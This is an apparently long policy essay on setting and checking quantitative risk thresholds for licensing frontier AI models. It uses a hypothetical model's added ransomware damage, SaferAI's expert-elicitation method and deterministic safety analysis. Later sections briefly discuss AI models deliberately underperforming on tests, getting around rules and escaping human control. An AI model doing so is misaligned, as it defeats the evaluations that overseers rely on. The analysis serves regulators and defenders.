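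Anthropic's earlier framework, published in June 2026, has a similar gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it would let governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The framework uses figures for computing power, revenue and research spending to define which companies it covers, but it does not define how much risk is significant.

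Vague terms can cause trouble for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on an undefined "severe risk". It compares this with a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years after it passed still had no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

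In a 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found similar faults in companies' cyber thresholds. Microsoft's refers to "meaningful" uplift and Amazon's to "material" uplift, and many frameworks are unclear about the baseline or whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. A few contain numbers. Magic, a small AI company, set its limit at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. Jackson and colleagues don't propose a definitive figure, but they think a good threshold should be quantitative and allow for uncertainty. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that an earlier Berkeley report recommended thresholds in eight categories of risk, including weapons, deception and models acting autonomously.

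### What the public would accept

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94 per cent of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death from flying commercially at 1 in 30 million per flight. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. The equivalent might be one conversation, a year of using AI or a year of living alongside it. Passengers also choose to fly, while a patient whose hospital loses its computers has not chosen to use Fenwick-3. People generally accept much higher risks from activities they choose than from those others impose on them.

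In the same survey, 80 per cent of respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Half would refuse a 1 per cent risk even in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. These answers show a strong preference for caution, but they leave a huge range for the limit, from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 100. A regulator would need to ask people about the risk it intends to limit, such as a yearly amount of cyber damage.

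Experts' estimates of current risk are far above any level the respondents said they wanted. In a study described by the University of Queensland (2026), where Noetel works, experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted. The definition of catastrophe covers events as unequal as a million deaths and $100 billion in losses, roughly the cost of one very destructive hurricane. The estimates also concern AI as a whole, so they do not show how much risk any single model adds.

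### Who chooses, and when

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) observed that companies have mostly set their own thresholds so far. This has some advantages, since engineers know which tests are practical and can revise them quickly. But a company has an interest in setting a limit that its next model will meet, and it can also change the limit. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key cyber operations. OpenAI later removed this figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

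Many companies have not stated a risk tolerance. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compared eight developers' practices with the European code of practice, which expects measurable thresholds and safety margins. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly relied on descriptions of capabilities. xAI had numerical limits, including answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but had not linked them to how harm might occur. The institute found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

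*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 7 per cent on setting a risk tolerance. The developer had described dangerous capabilities but hadn't stated the most risk it would accept, which would ideally be given as a probability and an amount of harm. Campos and colleagues point out that such a company still has a tolerance, because its choice of safeguards implies one, but outsiders can rarely work out what it is.

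Koessler and colleagues agree with Campos and colleagues that regulators are the most legitimate body to define risk thresholds. Developers and scientists can advise on which limits are achievable and measurable. Governments may choose badly too, particularly if they fear a strict limit would let a rival country move ahead. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* contrasts this arms-race reasoning with Starr's approach, which requires attention to public attitudes and values.

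Setting the threshold late causes problems whoever chooses it. Suppose a developer submits a risk estimate of $400 million a year before the regulator has published a limit. Officials can then set the limit at $500 million if they want the product on sale, or at $300 million if they distrust the company. The developer has also finished training by then, so it can no longer aim for either figure. A regulator will sometimes need to change a threshold as knowledge improves, but it can do so on a published schedule and use the new figure only for later applications.

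### Dividing a tolerance among models

Suppose the state decides to tolerate $3 billion a year in added expected damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. It fixes the baseline as a world without any model above a stated level of hacking ability, and includes a money value for deaths. Four companies, including Fenwick, each plan to sell one such model. The regulator has listed five scenarios: ransom demands against hospitals and other organisations, payment fraud, theft of trade secrets, sabotage of infrastructure, and attacks that spread through widely used software. It divides the tolerance equally:

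$3 billion ÷ 4 models ÷ 5 scenarios = $150 million

Fenwick-3 may therefore add at most $150 million a year in each scenario, or $750 million in total. Aviation regulators use similar arithmetic when they divide a total accident rate among about 100 types of failure. Because estimates are uncertain, the rules must also state which figure developers should compare with the limit, such as the mean or a high percentile.

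Equal shares are simple, but they can exclude the less damaging of two models. Fenwick-3 might add $200 million of damage through ransom demands and almost nothing through the other four scenarios. It would fail, while a model that added $140 million in every scenario, $700 million in all, would pass. The regulator could let developers move allowance between scenarios, but it would then have less control over any one kind of attack. Either way, the regulator should write the list of scenarios itself, because Fenwick could otherwise split ransom demands into attacks on hospitals and attacks on schools and claim a $150 million allowance for each.

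The division also leaves nothing for attacks nobody has listed. A more cautious regulator would first set aside part of the $3 billion for those attacks and for models whose weights are already public, since such models can add damage without any company applying for a licence.

The larger difficulty is that the number of models can grow quickly. If sixteen more companies got licences on the same terms, the twenty models could add $15 billion a year, five times the tolerance. If the regulator instead divided the $3 billion among all twenty, each scenario's share would fall to $30 million, and Fenwick-3 could exceed its limit without having changed. A company could also release three slightly different versions of one model and claim three shares.

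Adding up the shares may also misstate the total. Equivalent models can overlap, as in the earlier example where three of the four added nothing. Models may also be more dangerous together, if a criminal uses one to find flaws and another to write convincing messages to hospital staff. The regulator therefore needs to estimate the total itself rather than sum the figures in the applications.

The regulator could limit the number of licences, but this would protect the companies that applied first. A better arrangement might give each company one allowance for all its models, make the allowance expire every year and keep some back for newcomers. Companies would know when their limit might change, and could not gain by releasing extra versions. This arrangement would not help much if the number of companies grew as fast as the number of models.

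### Requirements that ignore probability

A tolerance threshold relies on a risk estimate, which may be wrong. Regulators in other industries therefore also use deterministic safety analysis, which tests whether a system survives a fixed list of severe scenarios and does not require estimating how likely they are.

Nuclear engineers call the scenarios on their list design-basis accidents. One is a sudden break in a reactor's cooling system. Designers must assume that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time, and show that emergency cooling still prevents damage to the core. They often add other pessimistic assumptions, such as slow operators. The reactor passes if measurements such as fuel temperature stay within fixed limits. Regulators consider probability when they choose the accidents, since they list only credible ones, but a designer cannot exclude a listed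 accident by arguing that it is rare.

Deterministic analysis tests a plant against a fixed list of accidents, so it can miss accidents that aren't on the list. Touzet and colleagues describe the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as a cascade of equipment failures and human errors that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict. The accident encouraged the nuclear industry to add probabilistic analysis, which analysts could use to study combinations of smaller faults.

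The US Navy relies on fixed requirements to an unusual degree. It started the SUBSAFE programme in 1963, after the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people on board. SUBSAFE aims only to ensure that the hull stays watertight and that the submarine can recover from flooding. Certification depends on "objective quality evidence", meaning statements based on observations, measurements or tests that somebody can verify, so a respected engineer's word does not count. For a valve that keeps out seawater, the evidence might include records of the metal it is made from and the pressure it withstood.

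Because nobody can verify a probability in this way, the Navy does not certify submarines on risk estimates. Touzet and colleagues note that analysts do use probabilistic methods for some new technology, for example to estimate the fire risk from lithium-ion batteries and improve a design. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost only the *Scorpion*, in 1968, which it had not certified under SUBSAFE. Better designs and training may explain part of the improvement.

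Banks mostly manage risk with probabilities, but their regulators add stress tests. The US Federal Reserve's 2025 test, for example, assumed 10 per cent unemployment and a 33 per cent fall in house prices, and large banks had to show that they would still have enough capital. The results of a stress test depend on the choice of scenario. The main scenario that the Federal Reserve published in February 2023 assumed falling interest rates. A month later, losses caused by rising rates brought down Silicon Valley Bank, which was not yet subject to the test.

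An AI regulator could write requirements of the same kind. Suppose it sets two for Fenwick-3. People without approved accounts must remain unable to use the model's hacking tools even if any one safeguard fails, and Fenwick must be able to cut off all access within an hour. The company can't avoid either requirement by submitting a low risk estimate.

Inspectors could check the second requirement with an unannounced drill. The first is harder to check, because testing a safeguard that relies on an AI model's judgement has limited value. Unlike a valve, which will probably withstand a pressure it has withstood before, a filter that has blocked 10,000 harmful requests may let through the next one because it is phrased differently.

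### Whether some risks must have zero probability

Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms from AI would be so severe that their probability "must be zero". They want regulators to require deterministic proofs of safety against those harms, and consider this in line with common practice in other industries.

The industries reviewed impose fixed requirements, but these do not reduce the probability of disaster to zero. A reactor that can survive every accident on its list can still be hit by a worse one, as at Fukushima, where the tsunami was more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for. SUBSAFE aims for "maximum reasonable assurance", and bank regulators test banks against recessions that are severe but plausible. Aviation regulators do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, but they tolerate a very small chance of a fatal combination. These precedents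 support demanding proof that a system survives particular failures, which is a much weaker requirement than zero probability of disaster.

Taken literally, a zero limit would also make a regulator ignore large differences in risk. A model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe and one with a 1 in a trillion chance would both fail. The regulator would have to refuse the safer model even if it greatly reduced some other danger, such as a pandemic.

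The reasons for the claim are stronger than its wording. Nobody can check whether the chance of human extinction from a model is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100, and nobody could tighten the rules after an extinction. Touzet and colleagues also suspect that regulators will begin to need hard guarantees at about the time risk models become less useful. By then, AI models may score full marks on the available tests or deliberately underperform on them. If so, estimates will be least reliable when the possible harm is greatest. This is a good reason not to accept a low estimate as sufficient evidence about the gravest harms, and a regulator can refuse to do so without claiming that their probability is zero.

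Engineers sometimes bring a risk close to zero by removing the hazard. A chemical works that keeps no chlorine cannot release any. Similarly, an AI system that can only choose among ten approved delivery routes cannot explain how to make a nerve agent. This approach suits systems with a narrow purpose, but customers want Fenwick-3 because it can do many things.

It is hard to prove that current general-purpose models are safe, for several reasons. Engineers design a reactor's parts according to known physical laws, but AI developers adjust billions of numerical values until a model performs well, and do not fully understand the result. They also cannot list every possible accident in advance, because the model has so many uses and may have abilities nobody expected. Unlike a reactor part, a model may also find a way around a rule. Some of the worst outcomes, such as loss of control over a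 powerful system, cannot be tested directly.

Researchers have proved some limited properties of AI systems. Wasil and colleagues describe work on certified robustness, which means proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's output. For instance, a researcher might prove that changing a few pixels in a particular photograph will not make a program mistake a stop sign for a speed limit. But to prove that Fenwick-3 will never help a criminal, someone would first have to define "help a criminal" in mathematical terms, and then prove that the model will not do so in response to any possible request.

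### What guaranteed-safe AI could offer

Touzet and colleagues call for urgent investment in provably safe AI. One research programme they cite is guaranteed-safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

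An insulin pump controlled by AI is a simple example. The world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar, and the specification would set the safe range. The verifier would approve a dose only with a proof that the patient's blood sugar would stay within that range. The guarantee would depend on the world model. If the model omitted the fact that alcohol can lower blood sugar, the proof would still be valid, but the patient could collapse after drinking.

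AI systems can increasingly write formal proofs, and a fairly simple program can check a proof that is too long for any person to follow. For Fenwick-3, the world model and the specification would be harder. The world model would have to include hospitals, criminals and what each might do with a newly discovered software flaw. The specification could not simply forbid certain answers, because a hospital's security team and a criminal might type the same question.

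A law that required such proof today would in effect ban every general-purpose model. Some supporters of zero probability might welcome that for models with the most dangerous abilities. A regulator that wanted to license any of them would need other evidence, though it could encourage developers to use proofs where this is already practical.

The most promising place to start using proofs is the ordinary software around a model. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core of roughly 9,000 lines of code, met its specification. Fenwick could try to prove that the account-checking program never connects an unapproved user to the hacking tools. Such a proof would give the regulator firm evidence for part of a fixed requirement without requiring Fenwick to estimate a probability. It would not show that approved users are honest, or that the model is harmless without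 the tools.

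## Building a risk model that yields a usable estimate

Fenwick-3 may add no more than $150 million of damage a year through ransom demands, so Fenwick has to estimate how much it would add. The company can't look this figure up, so it must build it from smaller estimates. SaferAI, the nonprofit research group behind Touzet and colleagues' proposal, has published a method for doing this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the baseline, pick key risk indicators, ask experts how AI would change each factor, and combine their answers by simulation. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

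### From a scenario to four factors

In this method, a scenario combines an attacker, a target and a way of attacking. Murray and colleagues sort cyberattacks into categories that produce 560 combinations, far too many to model. They remove implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and prioritise attacks that have often happened and that AI seems likely to help with. This favours familiar attacks over new ones. They consider this acceptable when looking 12 months ahead, but it would be harder to defend for a licence lasting several years.

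Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplied together, they give the expected damage per year. Here is Fenwick's model for ransom demands, with invented figures:

| Factor | Without Fenwick-3 | With Fenwick-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 130 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
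| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $40 million | $146.25 million |

Without the model, the groups make 1,000 attempts a year and 20 succeed. With it, they make 1,950 attempts and about 58 succeed. The uplift is $146.25 million minus $40 million, or $106.25 million. No single factor rises by more than half, but the total becomes almost 3.7 times as large because the increases multiply:

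1.3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 3.66

Fenwick may want to know which factor contributes most, to choose where to add safeguards. If it changes the factors one at a time, the answer depends on the order. The 30 extra groups add $12 million if Fenwick counts them first and $33.75 million if it counts them last. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the logarithms of the increases, which add instead of multiplying. On that measure, the number of attempts and the chance of success each account for about 31 per cent of Fenwick's increase, the number of groups for 20 per cent and the damage for 17 per cent.

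The chance of success is the most complicated factor, so the method divides it into steps. The cyber study takes these from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 types, such as gaining entry and stealing data. Fenwick might use three steps. Suppose a group has a 25 per cent chance of getting into a hospital's network, then a 40 per cent chance of spreading through it, then a 20 per cent chance of locking the files and destroying the backups. Multiplied together, these give a 2 per cent chance of success. If Fenwick-3 raises the first two figures to 30 and 50 per cent but doesn't help the group destroy backups that the hospital keeps offline, the chance of success rises to 3 per cent.

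Finer steps are easier to match with tests of an AI model, and they show where a defence would help most. But an expert who estimates the overall chance of a break-in can allow for routes that nobody has listed, while a list of steps leaves those routes out. Experts estimating different steps may also picture different attacks. If one is thinking of a stolen password and another of a software flaw, the product of their estimates may not describe any attack that could really happen.

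### Estimating the baseline

The cyber study's baseline is a world where criminals have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the study's easiest test. Murray and colleagues publish their full reasoning for one scenario, in which skilled groups use ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against companies with 75 to 250 employees.

The count of attackers started with about 700 "affiliates", the groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. About 200 of these were assumed to be skilled teams of around ten people. An estimated 80 of the 200 went after companies of this size, 32 of those 80 both stole and locked the data, and about 10 of those 32 got in through flaws in software exposed to the internet. The plausible range was 1 to 40 groups.

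They estimated in three ways how many attempts a group would make each year. Staff time would allow about 150, past successes implied 350, and the income needed to keep a team together implied 400. They settled on 200, giving the most weight to staff time.

Because the reasoning is public, outsiders can find discrepancies that a regulator given only the final figure could not. The estimate of 350, for example, assumes that about 10 per cent of attacks succeed technically, but multiplying the study's own most likely values for each step gives about 6 per cent. Using 6 per cent would raise the estimate to roughly 550.

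Fenwick's damage figure would raise similar questions. Pain and Romanosky (2026) put the median annual loss from a cybersecurity breach at nearly $3 million, and the average loss in the worst tenth of cases at over $28 million in 2024. If both figures describe the same set of breaches, the overall average must be about $4 million or more, because the worst tenth alone contributes $2.8 million. If Fenwick doubled its damage figures to match, its uplift would double to $212.5 million and exceed the limit. Fenwick could reply that small clinics lose less than the organisations in those figures, but it would need evidence.

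Murray and colleagues also tested whether expert review catches mistakes in a baseline. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model, along with the reasons for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity specialist, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer and one risk model. The reviewer could also draw on experience of ordinary cyberattacks, and nobody has comparable experience of what a new AI model adds.

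### From a test score to a risk factor

Fenwick then needs key risk indicators, such as test scores, to estimate how far its model would raise each factor. The most direct evidence would come from an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. Such studies are slow and expensive, and each covers only the models it tested. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, which anyone can run cheaply on each new model. They require that a benchmark's tasks resemble steps in the attack, that the research community accept the benchmark, and that it be unsaturated, meaning that the best models still score well below full marks.

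The cyber study uses two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. The researchers rank the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and choose several across the range. For each one, they ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest task an AI model can reliably solve, and to estimate values such as how many groups would then attack and how often they would succeed. A developer can then test a new model and look up the estimates that match its results.

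The last step is awkward because real models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to Murray and colleagues in 2025 came from a system that had found the flaws ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. In a procedure they call imperfect, they added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks total no more than 113. That run was the first 14 tasks, whose ranks total 105. They therefore modelled the system as able to solve all 14 of these tasks, although it had solved only two of them, and as unable to solve the three harder ones it had solved.

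### Asking the experts

In a Delphi study, experts give estimates separately, learn what the others think, and then estimate again. This is meant to let them share information without the most senior or talkative person deciding the answer. SaferAI uses a version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which the experts meet between the two rounds.

Each expert gives a three-point estimate: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They also state how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. One expert might say that groups with Fenwick-3 would make between 10 and 24 attempts a year, most likely 14.

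For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on medium-sized companies. It had ten factors, with five tasks for each, so every expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates per round. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work.

The discussion showed why the experts disagreed. Some expected AI to bring in new attackers, while others thought technical skill was not the main obstacle. Ransomware suppliers want affiliates they can trust, and one supplier, LockBit, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about the number of attempts. Some stressed how much work AI could automate, while others doubted that groups would want extra police attention. Another disagreement was over whether an AI model that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating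 a ransom. Some thought these abilities had become less closely linked since developers began training models heavily on technical tasks.

The experts agreed more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their estimates of quantities diverged more as the tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. The researchers also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One participant gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it.

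In a group of nine volunteers, one or two people could change the result. If Fenwick chose its own panel, it could pick specialists known to doubt that AI helps criminals much. A regulator would do better to choose the experts itself, or at least to require Fenwick to publish every estimate and the reasons for it.

### Combining the estimates

SaferAI connects the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. In Fenwick's network, the first box would hold the benchmark score, with arrows to the number of groups, the attempts, the steps of the attack and the damage. Entering a new score changes the probabilities in every box that depends on it.

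The network also contains rules for combining steps. If an attacker needs every step, the probabilities multiply. If any one of several routes is enough, the network works out the chance that at least one succeeds. For example, a group that tries both a stolen password (30 per cent) and a software flaw (20 per cent) gets in 44 per cent of the time, provided the two are independent:

1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44

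Murray and colleagues simplify in two ways that could make the total too low. They give routes missing from the diagram a probability of zero, although standard versions of these networks allow for them. They also leave out any link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, though more criminals would presumably join if attacks succeeded more often.

The method then combines the experts' ranges into a range for the total. Multiplying the best guesses would be unreliable, because a best guess is usually the most likely value, which may differ from the average. For quantities, the method uses a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the limits are 10 and 24 attempts and the most likely number is 14, the average is (10 + 56 + 24) ÷ 6 = 15, the figure in Fenwick's table.

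The next step is Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each round, the computer picks a value for each factor, choosing more likely values more often, and multiplies them. One round might pick 110 groups, 12 attempts each, a 2.5 per cent chance of success and $2 million, for a total of $66 million. Another might pick 160 groups, 20 attempts each, 4 per cent and $3 million, for a total of $384 million. After thousands of rounds, the results show how likely each total is, given what the experts believe. Within a round, all the values come from the same expert, because someone who expects AI to help a lot with one factor often expects the same of the others. Mixing experts at random would lose this link and make the range of totals too narrow.

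That range reflects uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates risks in which a few extreme events cause much of the harm, and they advise modelling those events separately. In 2024, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States, cost its owner about $3 billion. If Fenwick-3 added a 1 in 30 chance each year of another attack that size, expected yearly damage would rise by $100 million, nearly as much as Fenwick's whole estimate. An expert thinking about a typical hospital could easily leave out such an attack.

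### What the cyber study found

Nine human experts took weeks or months to work through one scenario, so Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, five invented identities, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and asked each for estimates. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

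The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the humans. The two groups gave similar probabilities, differing by less than 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts often gave lower figures for quantities, by as much as 70 per cent. Because these gaps multiplied, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI model, which makes little sense when the more capable model can do everything the other can.

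It is hard to know which group was more accurate. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but all five were the same AI model and may have shared its mistakes. A few very high estimates from the humans raised their average above the middle half of the results. A tenfold gap would matter more to Fenwick than any of the choices in its model, since ten times its uplift is over $1 billion.

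With those reservations, the study estimated that the best AI models of October 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase, because the simulated experts thought AI would help criminals research their victims and write personal messages. However, neither benchmark tests persuasive writing, so the scores provide little evidence about the ability that supposedly explains this increase.

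In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the fall came from a flaw in the procedure. The baseline allowed for a few very large values, and the simulated experts often replaced it with a narrower and more even range, which lowered the average even where they expected little change.

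Estimates of total risk were significantly higher for an AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and the uncertainty was greater in nearly every scenario. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the nine scenarios. AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions, though they think the comparisons may still help defenders decide what to work on first. Comparisons are not enough for a licensing regulator, which needs an estimate of the actual amount of risk.

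The study also estimates something slightly different from what a regulator would ask about, because it assumes that attackers have full use of the AI model, without safeguards, and that defenders do not improve. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which a developer would have to estimate and justify. Their scenarios are also much narrower than a regulator's are likely to be. The ransomware model covers about ten groups using one method of entry against companies of one size, while Fenwick's allowance covers all ransom demands. If a narrow model covered a quarter of the damage, and the rest of the damage grew at the same rate, the full uplift would be four times the modelled one.

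Such models could be tested against future events. One of the group's risk models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. Such a rise would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI ability, though, because AI models and criminals' habits change at the same time. Murray and colleagues also want to publish predictions before uplift studies take place.

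### When models outgrow the benchmark

In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of Cybench. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of the tasks Anthropic ran. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of them when allowed 30 attempts at each, according to Anthropic's system card. Cybench therefore no longer meets SaferAI's requirement that a benchmark be unsaturated.

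Suppose Fenwick-3 and its successor both solve every Cybench task, but only the successor can carry out a whole attack without human help. Both would get the same score and therefore the same values in the risk model, so Fenwick's estimate for the successor would stay at $146.25 million even though the danger had grown. The experts also disagreed most in their answers for the hardest tasks, so when the benchmark is saturated, the developer has to rely on the least certain part of the scale.

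Fenwick could switch to a harder benchmark, but it would have to ask the experts every question again. A process that takes a month per scenario may be too slow when new models make a benchmark too easy within a year or two. Simulated experts would be faster, but somebody would need to show that their quantitative estimates are reliable.

Public scores can also be out of date. Murray and colleagues could not find BountyBench results for the newest models, so they thought they had probably underestimated current risk. A licence applicant should run the tests on its own model. Fenwick would have to do this anyway, because nobody else can use its model yet.

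### Biological attacks and broader bands

Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI has estimated risks from biological weapons more directly. As Murray and colleagues describe it, he starts from a possible result of an uplift study: AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza. He then estimates how much more likely this would make an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist.

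A calculation of this kind might go as follows, with invented figures. One person with such training tries to start an epidemic every ten years, and 1 in 20 of those who manage to make the virus succeed in spreading it. The extra 10 percentage points then add:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/2,000 a year

If such an epidemic would kill a million people, the expected toll rises by 500 deaths a year. The middle figure could come from watching people work, which is an advantage over SaferAI's cyber models, where experts guess what a test score implies. The other two figures are as uncertain as before. If a would-be attacker appeared every year instead of every ten years, the estimate would be ten times higher, and no laboratory study can measure how often attackers appear.

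History provides only a loose check on a risk estimate. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but even 30 years without an attack would rule out only a yearly chance above about 1 in 10, at 95 per cent confidence.

When the numbers are too uncertain to state exactly, a modeller can use broad bands instead. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed this for AI in 2025. They multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that somebody would then misuse it, and the chance that the misuse would cause harm. They then place the risk on a ten-level matrix whose bands span orders of magnitude, with harms from marginal to globally catastrophic. Britain's National Risk Register also plots likelihood against impact, and Touzet and colleagues cite it as an example of an approach that falls between verbal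 descriptions and exact numbers.

Bands are quicker to produce and don't suggest precision that nobody has, but they work poorly when a threshold falls inside one. A band from $100 million to $1 billion would include both Fenwick's estimate and damage more than six times the limit. A regulator that planned to accept bands would need to set its thresholds at their edges.

Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues, also in 2025, measured the resources an attack requires instead of its probability. Drawing on more than 12,000 incidents in which attackers had used or tried to use AI, they looked for the steps that take at least a tenth of an attacker's resources and asked how much AI reduces what those steps require. This shows defenders where AI helps attackers most, but somebody would still have to estimate how many more attacks the reduction would lead to before a regulator could compare the result with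 a limit on damage.

### Risks that fit the method poorly

Murray and colleagues have so far tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks. They believe it can extend to biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because each has an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. They do not claim that it works for harms that build up gradually across society, such as job losses.

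Loss of control is the hardest of these to model. The paper acknowledges that it has no baseline in the usual sense, since a world without AI has no AI systems to escape human control. The other factors are also unclear. A thousand running copies of one model could count as a thousand actors or as one. There is also no record of past attempts from which to estimate the chance of success.

Deliberate underperformance on tests would be especially damaging because every factor in the risk model depends on the benchmark scores. All the estimates would be too low at once, and agreement among the experts would not reveal the error. Murray and colleagues expect that, in larger models, the chance of such underperformance could matter more than any other value.

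Manipulation raises a different problem because its harm can be hard to measure. A fraud victim's losses are easy to add up, but if an AI model slightly shifted millions of people's opinions, there would be no single event to count and no obvious financial loss.

Even within cybersecurity, the method is hard to apply to attacks that do not yet happen. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. The baseline is zero attackers, and any multiple of zero is zero, so experts would have to guess the number of attackers in a world with AI with nothing to compare it to. Even if the final figure for such a risk deserves little trust, writing out the scenario may still reveal a step that a safeguard could block.

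## Comparing an uncertain estimate with a threshold

Fenwick estimates ransom demands at $106.25 million a year, which is below the limit of $150 million. But Fenwick got that figure by multiplying together one average value for each factor, and the experts disagreed about the values. Whether Fenwick-3 passes depends on how the regulator's rules treat that disagreement.

### One estimate under three rules

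Suppose Fenwick runs its simulation, keeping each expert's answers together. Half of the results are below $106.25 million, and 5 per cent are more than ten times that. Multiplying several uncertain factors often produces roughly a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the result follows a bell curve. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, and the mean are:

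σ = ln 10 ÷ 1.645 = 1.40

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = $106.25 million × 2.664 = $283 million

The mean is far above the median because a result can be many times larger than the median but cannot fall below zero. The limit of $150 million is about a quarter of a standard deviation above the median on the logarithmic scale, so there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true uplift exceeds it.

| Figure the regulator compares with $150 million | Value | Result |
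|---|---|---|
| Median | $106 million | Pass |
| Mean | $283 million | Fail |
| 95th percentile | $1,063 million | Fail |

A regulator that uses the median accepts any chance below 50 per cent that the true uplift is over the limit. The advantage of the median is that one expert with an extreme opinion hardly moves it. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent, but prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3 per cent. That is a reasonable description of the world we probably live in. But a regulator is also accountable for the damage in less likely worlds, and the median would stay the same if the worst results were a hundred times worse.

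The mean fits the way the regulator set Fenwick's limit. The $3 billion tolerance was for expected damage, and the expected total is the sum of the means. If the estimates for all twenty shares of that tolerance each had a mean of $150 million, the expected total would be $3 billion. If all twenty instead looked like Fenwick's estimate, each would pass if judged by its median, but the expected total would be $5.7 billion. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, also compares the mean values from a plant's risk analysis with its guidelines. However, the mean depends heavily on the largest results, which experts know least about.

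Using the 95th percentile counts uncertainty against the developer, which suits a system where the developer bears the burden of proof. It also gives Fenwick a strong reason to collect better evidence. Using the mean does the same, though less strongly. If the 95th percentile were only three times the median, the mean would fall to $133 million and Fenwick would pass under that rule.

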